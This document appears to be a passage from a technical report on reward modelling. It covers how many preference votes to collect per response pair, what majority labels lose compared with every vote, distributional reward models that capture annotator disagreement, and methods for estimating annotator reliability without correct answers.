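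The comparison favours exact shares because both conditions used the same number of pairs, even though a real team would need a very large number of votes per pair to obtain exact shares. The experiment therefore shows how much extra votes help if they cost nothing. It doesn't include majority labels.

Liu, Pan and colleagues also suggest a cheaper way to get soft labels. Instructions could define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would prefer the response, so that a single annotator's answer estimates the vote share. This works only if people's estimates are right on average. The researchers assume they are, by analogy with a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was one pound off. People may be worse at guessing how many others share their taste, and the paper doesn't test how well they do it.

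### How much information do majority labels lose?

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on every vote with training on majority labels. In its theory, which the researchers revised in October 2026, each of n items gets m votes, and the chance of a "yes" vote on an item with features x is σ(θ·x). Here θ is a list of weights and σ is the logistic function.

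They had tasks such as image classification in mind, but the same formula also describes a simple reward model. Let x be the difference between the features of two responses, x_A − x_B, and let each response's reward be the sum of its features weighted by θ. Then θ·x is the difference in reward, and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. This covers a reward model that learns only a last layer on top of a frozen language model. Most reward models also learn the features, so the results apply to them only approximately.

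The direction of the weight vector determines which of two responses scores higher, and its length determines how lopsided a vote the model predicts. Cheng and colleagues prove the following for normally distributed features and large n and m.

| Training labels | Variance of the estimated direction | Estimated length |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote | Proportional to 1/(nm) | Correct |
| Majority labels | Proportional to 1/(n√m) | Too great, by a factor that grows as √m |

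Only training on every vote produces a calibrated model, one whose predicted probabilities match the vote shares. Training on majorities also improves more slowly as votes are added. With 100 votes per pair, quadrupling the number of votes cuts the variance to a quarter if training uses every vote, but only to a half if it uses majorities.

A majority of 100 votes is nearly certain to favour the more popular response unless the true split is closer to even than about 60 to 40, so a pair that splits people 65 to 35 gets the same label as one that splits them 95 to 5. Only pairs near an even split help determine the exact direction, and the range of splits that counts as "near" shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of votes per pair.

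Merging even a few votes into a majority label discards much of their information. The table uses Fisher information to show how many single votes a majority label is worth at best.

| True split | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 70 to 30 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

When people split 90 to 10 on a pair, the majority label from three votes carries slightly less information about the size of the reward difference than a single vote does, and the majority label from eleven votes carries almost none. This is because the occasional dissenting votes indicate how large the difference is, and the majority label discards those votes.

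The overall loss from merging votes therefore depends on how many pairs are close. Cheng and colleagues show that the variance with majority labels falls as 1/m^(1 − b/2), where b is near zero if a large share of pairs are almost evenly split and grows as such pairs become rarer. Normally distributed features give b = 1, which is the 1/√m in the first table. When b is close to zero, majority labels are nearly as good as using every vote. When b is above 2, adding votes makes the estimate worse, because the labels become so consistent that the weights can separate all the winners from all the losers, leaving the fit with no finite solution. Two people agree on 60–80% of pairs in typical preference data, which probably contain enough close pairs to keep b below 2.

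Majority labels alone don't contain enough information to undo the stretching. Cheng and colleagues prove that different combinations of weights, numbers of annotators and voting behaviour can produce identical majority labels. A dataset that publishes only those labels should at least state how many people voted on each pair.

### When are majority labels safer?

The advantage of using every vote depends on the votes following the logistic curve. They may not, for example if some annotators guess a fixed fraction of the time or if some are much more careful than others. With a wrong curve, the variance of the direction when training uses every vote becomes

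(a + b/m) / n

where b now stands for the randomness of the votes and a for the mismatch between the assumed curve and the real one. More votes on the same pairs reduce b/m but leave a unchanged. With majority labels, the variance keeps falling as 1/√m under similar conditions, so they eventually win if each pair has enough votes. A majority of many votes depends mainly on which response is more popular, so the exact shape of the curve matters less.

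How many votes are enough depends on the sizes of a and b, which Cheng and colleagues don't estimate for preference data. With three to five votes per pair, training on majority labels might never do as well as training on every vote. Researchers can avoid the choice if they can estimate the real curve, or each annotator's reliability, from the data, because training on every vote then regains its faster 1/m rate.

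The theory also assumes that all annotators share the same weights θ, so they can differ in how reliably they vote but not in their values. On every pair, all annotators must be more likely than not to choose the same response as each other. If 60% of annotators wanted short answers and 40% wanted long ones, majority labels would consistently favour short answers, and more votes would only make this more certain. The proof of robustness therefore doesn't show that merging is safe when annotators have different tastes.

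### Tests on bird photographs and other images

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on image datasets with many votes per image. In BlueBirds, 39 crowd workers judged whether each of 108 photographs showed an indigo bunting or a blue grosbeak, two species that look alike. They trained simple classifiers on votes from 1 to 35 workers, using either every vote or only the majority label for each image, and repeated the experiment 100 times. More votes reduced the classification error with both methods, but using every vote gave significantly lower error and better calibration.

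The second dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 votes on each of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. More than 80% of the pictures had unanimous votes, so the labels were mostly identical whether or not the votes were merged, and the results hardly differed. Using every vote did better than merging when the researchers kept only the 441 pictures with at most 90% agreement. They had predicted that using every vote would have a larger advantage on less noisy problems, which doesn't fit well with the similar results on the full dataset.

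In the last experiment, a neural network supplied artificial votes on 60,000 images. Training on every vote worked better than training on majority labels or on labels from two standard methods that estimate how reliable each annotator is. Those two methods worked better when they produced soft labels than when they chose a single label for each image. But the artificial votes followed the same formula that the classifier assumed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the formula is wrong.

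All three experiments kept the images fixed and varied the number of votes. They are good evidence about merging, at least for images, but they don't test whether collecting votes on new images would have helped more than adding votes to the same ones.

### What can a few votes show about one pair?

With m independent votes, the standard error of a vote share is √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true share. The table shows how slowly this error shrinks as m grows.

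| Votes | Standard error of a 70% share | Chance that an evenly divided population looks unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.065 | Practically zero |

If a population splits 70 to 30, three annotators drawn from it will vote 3–0 for the favourite 34% of the time and 2–1 for it 44% of the time, and a majority will vote against it 22% of the time. Even fifty votes leave a lot of uncertainty about the reward difference. A result of 35 to 15 implies a difference of 0.85, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 1.45.

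One remedy for small samples is to add an imaginary vote to each side. If k of N people choose A, the estimated share becomes

(k + 1) / (N + 2)

so a 3–0 vote counts as 0.80 instead of 1, and the implied reward difference is 1.39 instead of infinity. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) applies this formula to items with three to six votes each, as a softer standard for testing hate speech classifiers.

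The formula is less suitable for training a reward model because it shrinks reward differences. If the true split is 90 to 10 and every pair has three votes, the adjusted labels average 0.74, and the model would learn a difference of about 1.05 instead of 2.20. Majority labels exaggerate reward differences. The unadjusted vote shares are unreliable for any single pair, but they average out to the true split.

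A reward model can learn from single votes because the errors cancel across many similar pairs. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares this pooling with estimating every pair separately, for a case where annotators compare each of K responses with all the others. A reward model can use all K − 1 comparisons that involve a response to estimate its score. A model that treats each pair separately can represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but it has only one pair's votes for each estimate. The upper bound on its largest error is about √K times as large. This calculation assumes that preferences follow a single score per response. If they don't, pooling can give precise estimates that misrepresent the preferences.

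The number of votes a pair needs depends on what the votes are for. One can be enough to train a reward model, but dozens are needed to tell whether a particular pair is contested. Two votes per pair are enough to estimate average agreement across a dataset if it has enough pairs, because the two votes on each pair either match or differ.

### New pairs or repeat votes?

Suppose a team collects N votes in total, with m votes per pair, so it has n = N/m pairs. Substituting n = N/m into the results of Cheng and colleagues gives the variance of the estimated direction.

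| Training method | Variance with n pairs and m votes each | Variance with N votes in total |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote, correct model | c/(nm) | c/N |
| Majority labels | c/(n√m) | c√m/N |
| Every vote, wrong model | (a + b/m)/n | (am + b)/N |

Here c is a constant that can differ between the first two rows. If the model is correct and training uses every vote, it makes no difference whether the votes go to new pairs or old ones. With majority labels, the variance is about √m times higher than with every vote, so new pairs are better. If training uses every vote but the model is wrong, new pairs are also better, because only they reduce the effect of the mismatch.

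If the company with 30,000 votes collected three on each of 10,000 pairs and merged them into one label per pair, the labels would hold about as much information as 20,000 single votes, assuming people split 70 to 30 on each pair. Labelling 30,000 pairs once each would keep the information from all 30,000 votes.

New pairs also help a reward model learn which features matter and handle prompts it wasn't trained on. A third vote on the same two answers doesn't help much with either. The theory leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the features are known and that new pairs resemble old ones.

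#### What if new pairs are expensive?

The calculation includes only the cost of votes. If creating a pair costs as much as h votes, a budget of N votes covers N/(m + h) pairs with m votes each. With majority labels, the variance is then proportional to (m + h)/√m, which is lowest when m = h. If recording two clips on a real robot costs as much as six votes, about six votes per pair is best. If every vote is kept and the model is correct, the variance is proportional to 1 + h/m, so each extra vote per pair still reduces it, but by less than the one before. At h = 6, going from one vote to six cuts the variance from 7 units to 2, and going to twelve cuts it only to 1.5.

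New pairs are usually cheap for chatbots. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI put the cost of annotating a pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and the time at ten seconds to five minutes. Generating two short answers probably costs less. Simulated robot experiments are also cheap to run, but useful pairs can be scarce because the policy has to improve before it produces new behaviour. The fifty-vote walker experiment needed about 100,000 votes per task for only 2,000 pairs, which makes sense for studying disagreement but would be wasteful for training a reward model.

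Quality can matter more than the number of pairs or votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also describes a reward model that beat the previous best open model after training on 290,000 carefully selected pairs, 1.8% of the selected data, whereas adding millions of unselected pairs had barely helped. Extra pairs or votes help only if they are right on average, and extra votes don't correct a mistake that annotators share.

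*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) shows that the best mix of weak and high-quality labels can depend on the budget. In five question-answering tasks, weak labels cost $0.10 each and high-quality labels cost $1. Buying only weak labels was best with budgets up to $64, and buying only high-quality labels was best above $1,024. These thresholds don't carry over to preference votes, because a majority of ten votes isn't equivalent to one expert label. But the result suggests that the advantage of quantity can fade once a model has enough examples.

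#### Votes for testing reward models

A team also needs votes to find out which of two reward models is more accurate. Dorner and Hardt (2024) study this problem in *Don't Label Twice* for any two yes-or-no classifiers, including reward models that predict the winner of a pair. They prove that with a large enough budget, collecting one vote on each of many items is more likely to identify the better classifier than taking the majority of several votes on each of fewer items. Exact calculations for nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, label error and budget gave the same result for smaller budgets.

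Merging three votes per item into one label increases the expected gap in measured accuracy between the two classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5. Using the same votes to label three times as many items, with one vote each, reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is a larger improvement. The proof assumes that each item has a correct answer, that annotators are more likely than not to give it, and that unlabelled items are cheap. The conclusion can fail if annotators' mistakes systematically favour the worse classifier.

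This qualifies the conclusion of Nie and colleagues at Meta that single votes are too noisy to measure progress. Their concern is reasonable if the number of test pairs is fixed, but a larger set of single-vote pairs might have shown the progress just as clearly with the same number of votes.

#### What have experiments found?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have kept the total number of preference votes constant while varying the number per pair. A team could run this test on MultiPref by training one reward model on a single vote from each of 10,000 pairs and another on all four votes from each of 2,500 pairs. *ResponseRank* trained on one randomly chosen vote per MultiPref pair, but only to imitate typical preference data.

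In the closest result, again from Meta, reward models trained on three votes per pair were no more accurate overall than those trained on one vote for each of the same pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model had been correct and random variation in the votes had been the main limit on accuracy, the extra votes should have helped. They were not worth collecting here, perhaps because the mismatch between the model and the votes was the bigger problem or because there was already enough data.

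Earlier evidence on training comes from other tasks and is mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study in which repeat labels were better than new examples for some decision-tree learners when the labels were very noisy. They also cite a 2021 study, closer to reward modelling, in which new examples were better for fine-tuning language models with realistic levels of noise.

Experiments on predicting or measuring people's judgements also disagree, mainly because they have different goals:

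- For *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), researchers predicted how a panel would label emotions. Spreading votes over more items beat concentrating them in all 15 budgets tested, significantly so in 14. On one dataset, the first extra vote on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.58 and the second by only 0.22.
- In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rankings were more stable when people rated n documents once than when they rated half as many documents twice.
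- *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports the opposite for some comparisons between AI models, where as many as 100 responses per item gave more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items.
- *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) likewise found that some tests with a budget of 1,000 responses worked best with 40 or 100 per item, which leaves only 25 or 10 items.

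The tests that favoured 40 or 100 responses used measures such as the distance between two whole distributions of answers. A distribution is hard to estimate from one or two responses, so it makes sense to concentrate the responses on fewer items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reviews earlier work and similarly concludes that the best allocation depends on the objective. A reward model that only has to rank model outputs needs new pairs more than repeat votes, but measuring how people divide over a particular pair requires many votes on it.

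## Can a reward model learn where people disagree?

Annotators might split evenly between two responses because they can't tell them apart or because the question has several good answers. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with fifty people choosing the better answer to "What's the best season of the year?" They might split evenly between "fall" and "autumn" because the words mean the same thing, or between "fall" and "summer" because they like different seasons.

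A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent the difference between an even split where annotators barely care and one where they strongly disagree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both mean a reward difference of zero. After training on these scores, a policy that always writes "fall" instead of "autumn" does little harm, but one that always sides with a 60% majority on a divisive question gives the other 40% answers they dislike.

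Researchers have tested several of the remedies below only on how well they predict votes, which is easier to show than a better policy.

### What single-score models predict for contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from a language model with 8 billion parameters. One version used majority labels and the other used every vote as a separate training example. They then sorted the test pairs by how people had voted:

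- On agreed pairs, nobody voted against the majority's favourite.
- On tied pairs, most annotators called a tie.
- On contested pairs, annotators chose opposite winners and at least one had more than a slight preference.
- Strongly contested pairs are the contested ones where each response had someone who strongly preferred it.

The table gives the average probability that each reward model assigned to its own favourite, so the lowest possible value is 0.5.

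| Pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Tied | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strongly contested | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones, and most confident about the strongly contested ones. Training on every vote made the model less confident about all pairs, but it still didn't separate contested pairs from agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, both models were only slightly less confident about contested pairs.

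A Bradley-Terry model can represent a split vote by giving the two responses similar scores, and training on every vote should push it to do so. These models did give lower probabilities on tied pairs, so they had learned something about when people are indifferent, but they couldn't tell from the text of new responses which pairs would divide people. One likely reason is that contested responses often differ in obvious ways, such as length, and the model learns to give such responses very different scores.

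The test is also harder than it looks because MultiPref has only four votes per pair. If, for every pair, 80% of people preferred the same response, four annotators would all agree on only 41% of pairs. Some pairs are therefore contested rather than agreed only because of which annotators happened to vote.

### Predicting a spread as well as a score

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the single score with a normal distribution. Their model predicts a mean μ for each response, which is its average reward across annotators, and a standard deviation s, which is how much annotators differ about it. The difference in reward between responses A and B is then also normally distributed:

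r(A) − r(B) ~ N( μ_A − μ_B, s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B )

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators who judge two similar responses alike. During training, ρ is proportional to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

Fixed cut-offs convert this difference into an answer. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction counts as a slight preference, and a larger one in either direction counts as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each answer matches its share of the annotators' votes.

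The table, calculated for this report, shows how this separates the two seasons questions. The mean difference is zero in both rows, so the winners split evenly.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Strong preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model could detect contested pairs by ranking pairs by |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(s_A + s_B), where μ and s are the mean and spread for each response and λ was tuned on separate data. A low value indicates disagreement because the spread is large compared with the difference in means. For the single-score models, they took a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier to predict how many annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and used the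 predicted share of 1s and 5s to measure disagreement.

They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
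| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, full answers | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by 0.16 on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. But part of the gain on MultiPref comes from the rule used for the single-score models, which treats a small gap between two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement. These models have an AUROC below 0.5 on MultiPref, which means that contested pairs tended to have larger gaps than agreed ones. Reversing the rule would raise the AUROC of the Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote from 0.438 to 0.562 and cut the gain to about 0.05. On HelpSteer2, reversing the rule would make little difference, and the classifier would still be ahead by 0.13.

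Given one contested pair and one agreed pair from MultiPref, the model identifies the contested one 62% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. That may be enough to find candidates for closer inspection. Zhang and colleagues used the rating classifier to rank the prompts in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark, and read the 50 it predicted to be most divisive. For 21 of them, some responses complied with the request and others didn't, and 8 were underspecified. They didn't read a random sample for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the classifier helped.

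### Why winners alone can't determine the spread

The mean-and-variance model that learned only from winners did badly on accuracy as well as detection. Its method comes from earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, and it ignores ties and strength of preference. Fang and colleagues explain what such a model can't learn. If the two rewards are independent, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

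P(A ≻ B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Suppose the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1. The formula gives 76%. If the means differ by 3 and both standard deviations are 3, it also gives 76%. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number never changes a prediction, so no quantity of votes can determine the scale.

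Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own reward scale without changing any predicted vote. This is a bigger problem than a single unknown scale for the whole dataset, which researchers could fix by convention. When a pair splits evenly, the means are equal and any standard deviations fit. A mean-and-variance model can therefore represent the difference between "fall or autumn" and "fall or summer", but it can't learn which is which from the winners of those two pairs. It can learn this from ties and strong preferences, because the cut-offs in the model from Zhang and colleagues fix the scale of the rewards.

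#### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with a second kind of label. As well as the votes on pairs, each response gets a rating of bad, normal or good. Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, separate the three grades. If q₁ is the share of people who put a response above the lower threshold and q₂ is the share who put it above the upper one, then z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂) give

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

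Two equations are enough for two unknowns. With thresholds at −1 and 1, two responses can have the same mean and different spreads:

| Bad | Normal | Good | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 68% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| 31% | 38% | 31% | 0 | 2 |

In a simulation with known true values, training on votes and anchors recovered both the means and the standard deviations. The anchored model did better than the unanchored one even when 40% of the anchor labels were wrong.

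The experiments on real responses depart from this theory. Preference datasets rarely include such ratings, so Fang and colleagues generated them with a strong existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, or with one of two DeepSeek language models as a judge. Each source gave each response one score, and the researchers used the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores as thresholds. A single score contains no information about how people differ, so the anchors can show that a response is good but not that a third of people would call it bad. The learned spread may therefore reflect the network's uncertainty about the judge's score as well as disagreement among annotators.

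They trained reward models on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest models, which have one billion parameters, with Skywork anchors. The Bradley-Terry models used soft labels.

| Training data | RewardBench: Bradley-Terry | RewardBench: mean and variance | RewardBench: with anchors | PPE-P: Bradley-Terry | PPE-P: mean and variance | PPE-P: with anchors |
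|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 59.0% | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 57.5% | 57.8% | 58.8% |

Without anchors, adding a variance didn't reliably help. With them, accuracy rose on every dataset, but by no more than 1.3 points over Bradley-Terry on human preferences. The large gain on RewardBench after training on MultiPref is partly due to a baseline that did worse than guessing, though models with eight billion parameters also improved there, from 72.6% to 82.9%. PersonalLLM's votes come from ten reward models instead of people, so its results are weak evidence about human disagreement.

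The anchors may have helped simply because they came from a better model. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, well above any of the models trained with its labels. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same anchors, with no variance, would show how much of the gain comes from modelling disagreement, but Fang and colleagues don't report one. Discarding the evenly split pairs also removed the cases where it matters most to distinguish indifference from strong disagreement.

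#### Distributions with two peaks

A reward model that predicts a normal distribution can get the mean and variance right and still miss a split in opinion, because a normal distribution has only one peak. If half of people love a response and half hate it, the model can only predict a wide spread centred on a lukewarm opinion, even though nobody holds that opinion.

The rating classifier avoids this because it can put high probabilities on both 1 and 5. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also predicts a probability for each step on a rating scale, but trains on preference pairs. It uses the variance of that distribution to measure the model's confidence, but the variance can be high either because people disagree or because the model was trained on too few similar responses.

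*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) predicts rewards using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. A small network starts from a random number and removes noise from it in steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response, until it reaches a reward. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of rewards, which can take any shape. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, the model's distributions had more separate peaks where people disagreed more.

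Their version for preference pairs has less to learn from. It trains on 273,000 pairs with one winner and one loser each, and the target rewards are always one point apart. The targets don't reflect how a larger crowd would have voted, so the model can learn about disagreement only from conflicting labels on similar pairs.

### Matching the vote share with several reward functions

Halpern and colleagues train a small set of ordinary reward functions, each representing one consistent point of view, instead of one reward model that predicts a distribution. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer A, then functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher.

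Formally, each function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. The set's predicted vote share for A is the total weight of the functions that score A above B:

p̂(A ≻ B) = Σ α_j · 1[ r_j(A) > r_j(B) ]

The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p)² over prompts and pairs of responses is at most ε, where p is the true vote share and p̂ is the set's estimate of it. An ε of 0.01 means a typical error of ten percentage points.

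#### How many functions does it take?

Giving each person their own reward function would match the votes perfectly but would be impractical. Halpern and colleagues prove that about 1/ε functions are enough to keep the average squared error in predicted vote shares within ε, however many people there are. In a simple version of the argument, we draw k people at random and give their reward functions equal weight. On a pair with vote share p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one draw must do as well as the average draw, so 25 functions can achieve an ε of 0.01.

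This shows that a small set exists but doesn't give a way to find it, because nobody has a complete reward function for even one person. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard. Even with a single prompt, a finite list of responses and the exact vote share for every pair, no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. This is because some combinations of vote shares are impossible if each person's preferences are consistent. For example, if everyone prefers A to B and B to C, nobody can prefer C to A. A fast algorithm for finding calibrated sets could also be used to recognise impossible combinations quickly, and that would solve other problems known to be hard. The result concerns perfect calibration in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good approximations.

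A calibrated set could include a function with extreme preferences. Another theorem limits the total weight of such outliers and shows that removing them worsens calibration by only a limited amount. But an outlier must disagree with people at least twice as often as the best possible function does, which no function can do when the data is very divided. In MultiPref, the majority has 63% of the votes on average, so even a function that always chose the minority's answer would disagree with only 63% of votes. The best function disagrees with at least 37%, so an outlier would have to disagree with at least 74%.

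The functions also needn't correspond to real groups of people. If annotators split evenly on each of two pairs, those who chose the first response in one pair may have chosen either response in the other. The vote shares are the same either way, and infinitely many populations can produce them.

#### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues build the set one reward model at a time. The first trains on the vote shares. Each later one trains on the error left by the existing set, and they then adjust the weights to fit the votes as well as possible. They built sets of eight for MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries.

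They compared each set of functions with the lowest error a single function could achieve by picking a winner for every pair. When people split 70 to 30 on a pair, such a function predicts 100% for the majority's choice and has a squared error of 0.09. On all four datasets, two to four functions were enough to beat this limit on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six.

But the limit is easy to beat when people are divided. Predicting 50% for every pair requires no knowledge, and its average squared error differs from the limit by exactly 0.75 minus the average majority share. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how that guess would compare.

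| Dataset | Average majority share | Error from always predicting 50%, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit summaries | 84% | 0.09 higher |

The result on the Reddit summaries is therefore the most convincing, and the one on MultiPref shows little by itself. The limit also excludes the obvious alternative, a single Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels. Such a model can predict 70%, and the comparison does not show that several functions predict vote shares better.

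A set of reward functions also provides several coherent points of view to train policies on. A chatbot could show users a range of answers, let them choose a policy that suits them, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. To check that the functions differed, Halpern and colleagues had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed substantially, though least for the Reddit summaries. Real differences in taste would produce this result, but so would noise in the later functions, which train on the errors left by the earlier ones.

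### Adding disagreement to the loss as a margin

Padmakumar and colleagues keep the single score and change the loss instead. They subtract a margin m from the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one:

Loss = −ln σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m )

If k of the n votes on a pair of responses go to one of them, the margin is m = |k − n/2| / (n/2). It is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.8 for 9 to 1 and 0 for an even split. To reach the same loss, the reward model has to put a larger gap between the scores of two responses when more people agree on which is better.

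Even with a margin, training still separates the scores of responses that annotators disagree about. When votes are evenly split, the margin m is zero and the loss is the ordinary one for a single winner, which always favours a larger gap. If the two scores are equal, the gradient pushing them apart has magnitude 0.50 for an evenly split pair and 0.73 for a unanimous one. With a soft label of 0.5, that gradient would be zero.

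Collecting new votes for existing datasets would have cost too much, so Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 70B, judge each training pair ten times and used the variation in its answers as a proxy for disagreement among people. For the test, three annotators looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. The test therefore measures agreement with estimated votes rather than actual ones.

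| Test pairs | Number | Correlation, standard model | Correlation, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the datasets used in training | 100 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| From two other datasets | 50 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The improvement appears on questions with several correct answers, as expected. But with only 50 pairs, a correlation near 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.12, so chance could account for the largest gain in the table. Tuning could also explain some of the difference, because the new model's learning rate was tuned in a separate search, while the standard model was a publicly released one.

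### Do these methods produce better policies?

Zhang and colleagues, Halpern and colleagues, and Padmakumar and colleagues report results on predicting or detecting split votes, but none of them trained a policy on their reward models. Halpern and colleagues use rankings in place of policies, but only to show that their reward functions would favour different responses.

Fang and colleagues used reward models fitted to MultiPref to train a one-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 examples, then scored its responses to 500 new prompts with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b. Policies trained with the anchored reward models kept high scores throughout. With the unanchored mean-and-variance model, or with Bradley-Terry and majority labels, scores soon fell as the policies learned to produce responses that their own reward models overrated. The anchored models were also better at picking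 the best of up to 64 responses.

For that selection test, the researchers tried replacing the mean with a lower point on the predicted distribution:

reward = μ + Φ⁻¹(q) · s

At q = 0.25, this subtracts about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so a response predicted to divide people needs a higher mean to win. Lower values of q led to better choices, as scored by UltraRM. Avoiding uncertain responses would have this effect whether the uncertainty came from disagreement among people or from gaps in what the model had learned.

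Wang and colleagues also report better policies when their diffusion model supplied the reward. Fang and colleagues measured their gains with UltraRM, which gives each response a single score. That score can't show whether the new policy pleased more people or only moved closer to what UltraRM scores highly. With votes from several annotators on each prompt, researchers could count how many people were dissatisfied with each policy, as well as see which policy won on average.

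## Can unreliable annotators be told apart from a minority with other preferences?

If 70% of a pair's votes go to response A, the other 30% may come from people who prefer B, people who misunderstood the instructions, or people who clicked without reading. A reward model that learns from vote shares counts all of them equally. Researchers would like to give careless annotators less weight, but preference data has no correct answers to check votes against, and someone who often votes against the majority may be careful but have different preferences.

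### Scoring annotators without correct answers

Accurate annotators who vote independently agree with one another more often than careless ones do. Suppose for now that one response in every pair is better, and that an annotator's accuracy is the share of pairs on which they choose it. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while two who are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52%.

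The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene turned this idea into a method in 1979. Their model gives each annotator a table of error rates, which lists how often the person gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. Fitting the model takes four steps:

1. Guess the correct answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their votes with the guesses.
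3. Update the guesses, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This procedure can settle on a poor solution if the first guesses are bad. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, 2013) estimated accuracy directly from how the votes vary together. They developed their method, the Spectral Meta-Learner, to combine the predictions of computer programs, but the mathematics is the same for people.

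### The Spectral Meta-Learner

Code a vote for the left-hand response as +1 and a vote for the right-hand one as −1. Assume that each side is better on half the pairs, that annotators are equally accurate whichever side is better, and that they make their mistakes independently. Each person's votes then average zero, so the covariance of two people's votes is the average of their product. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. If their accuracies are a and b,

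covariance = [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] − [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

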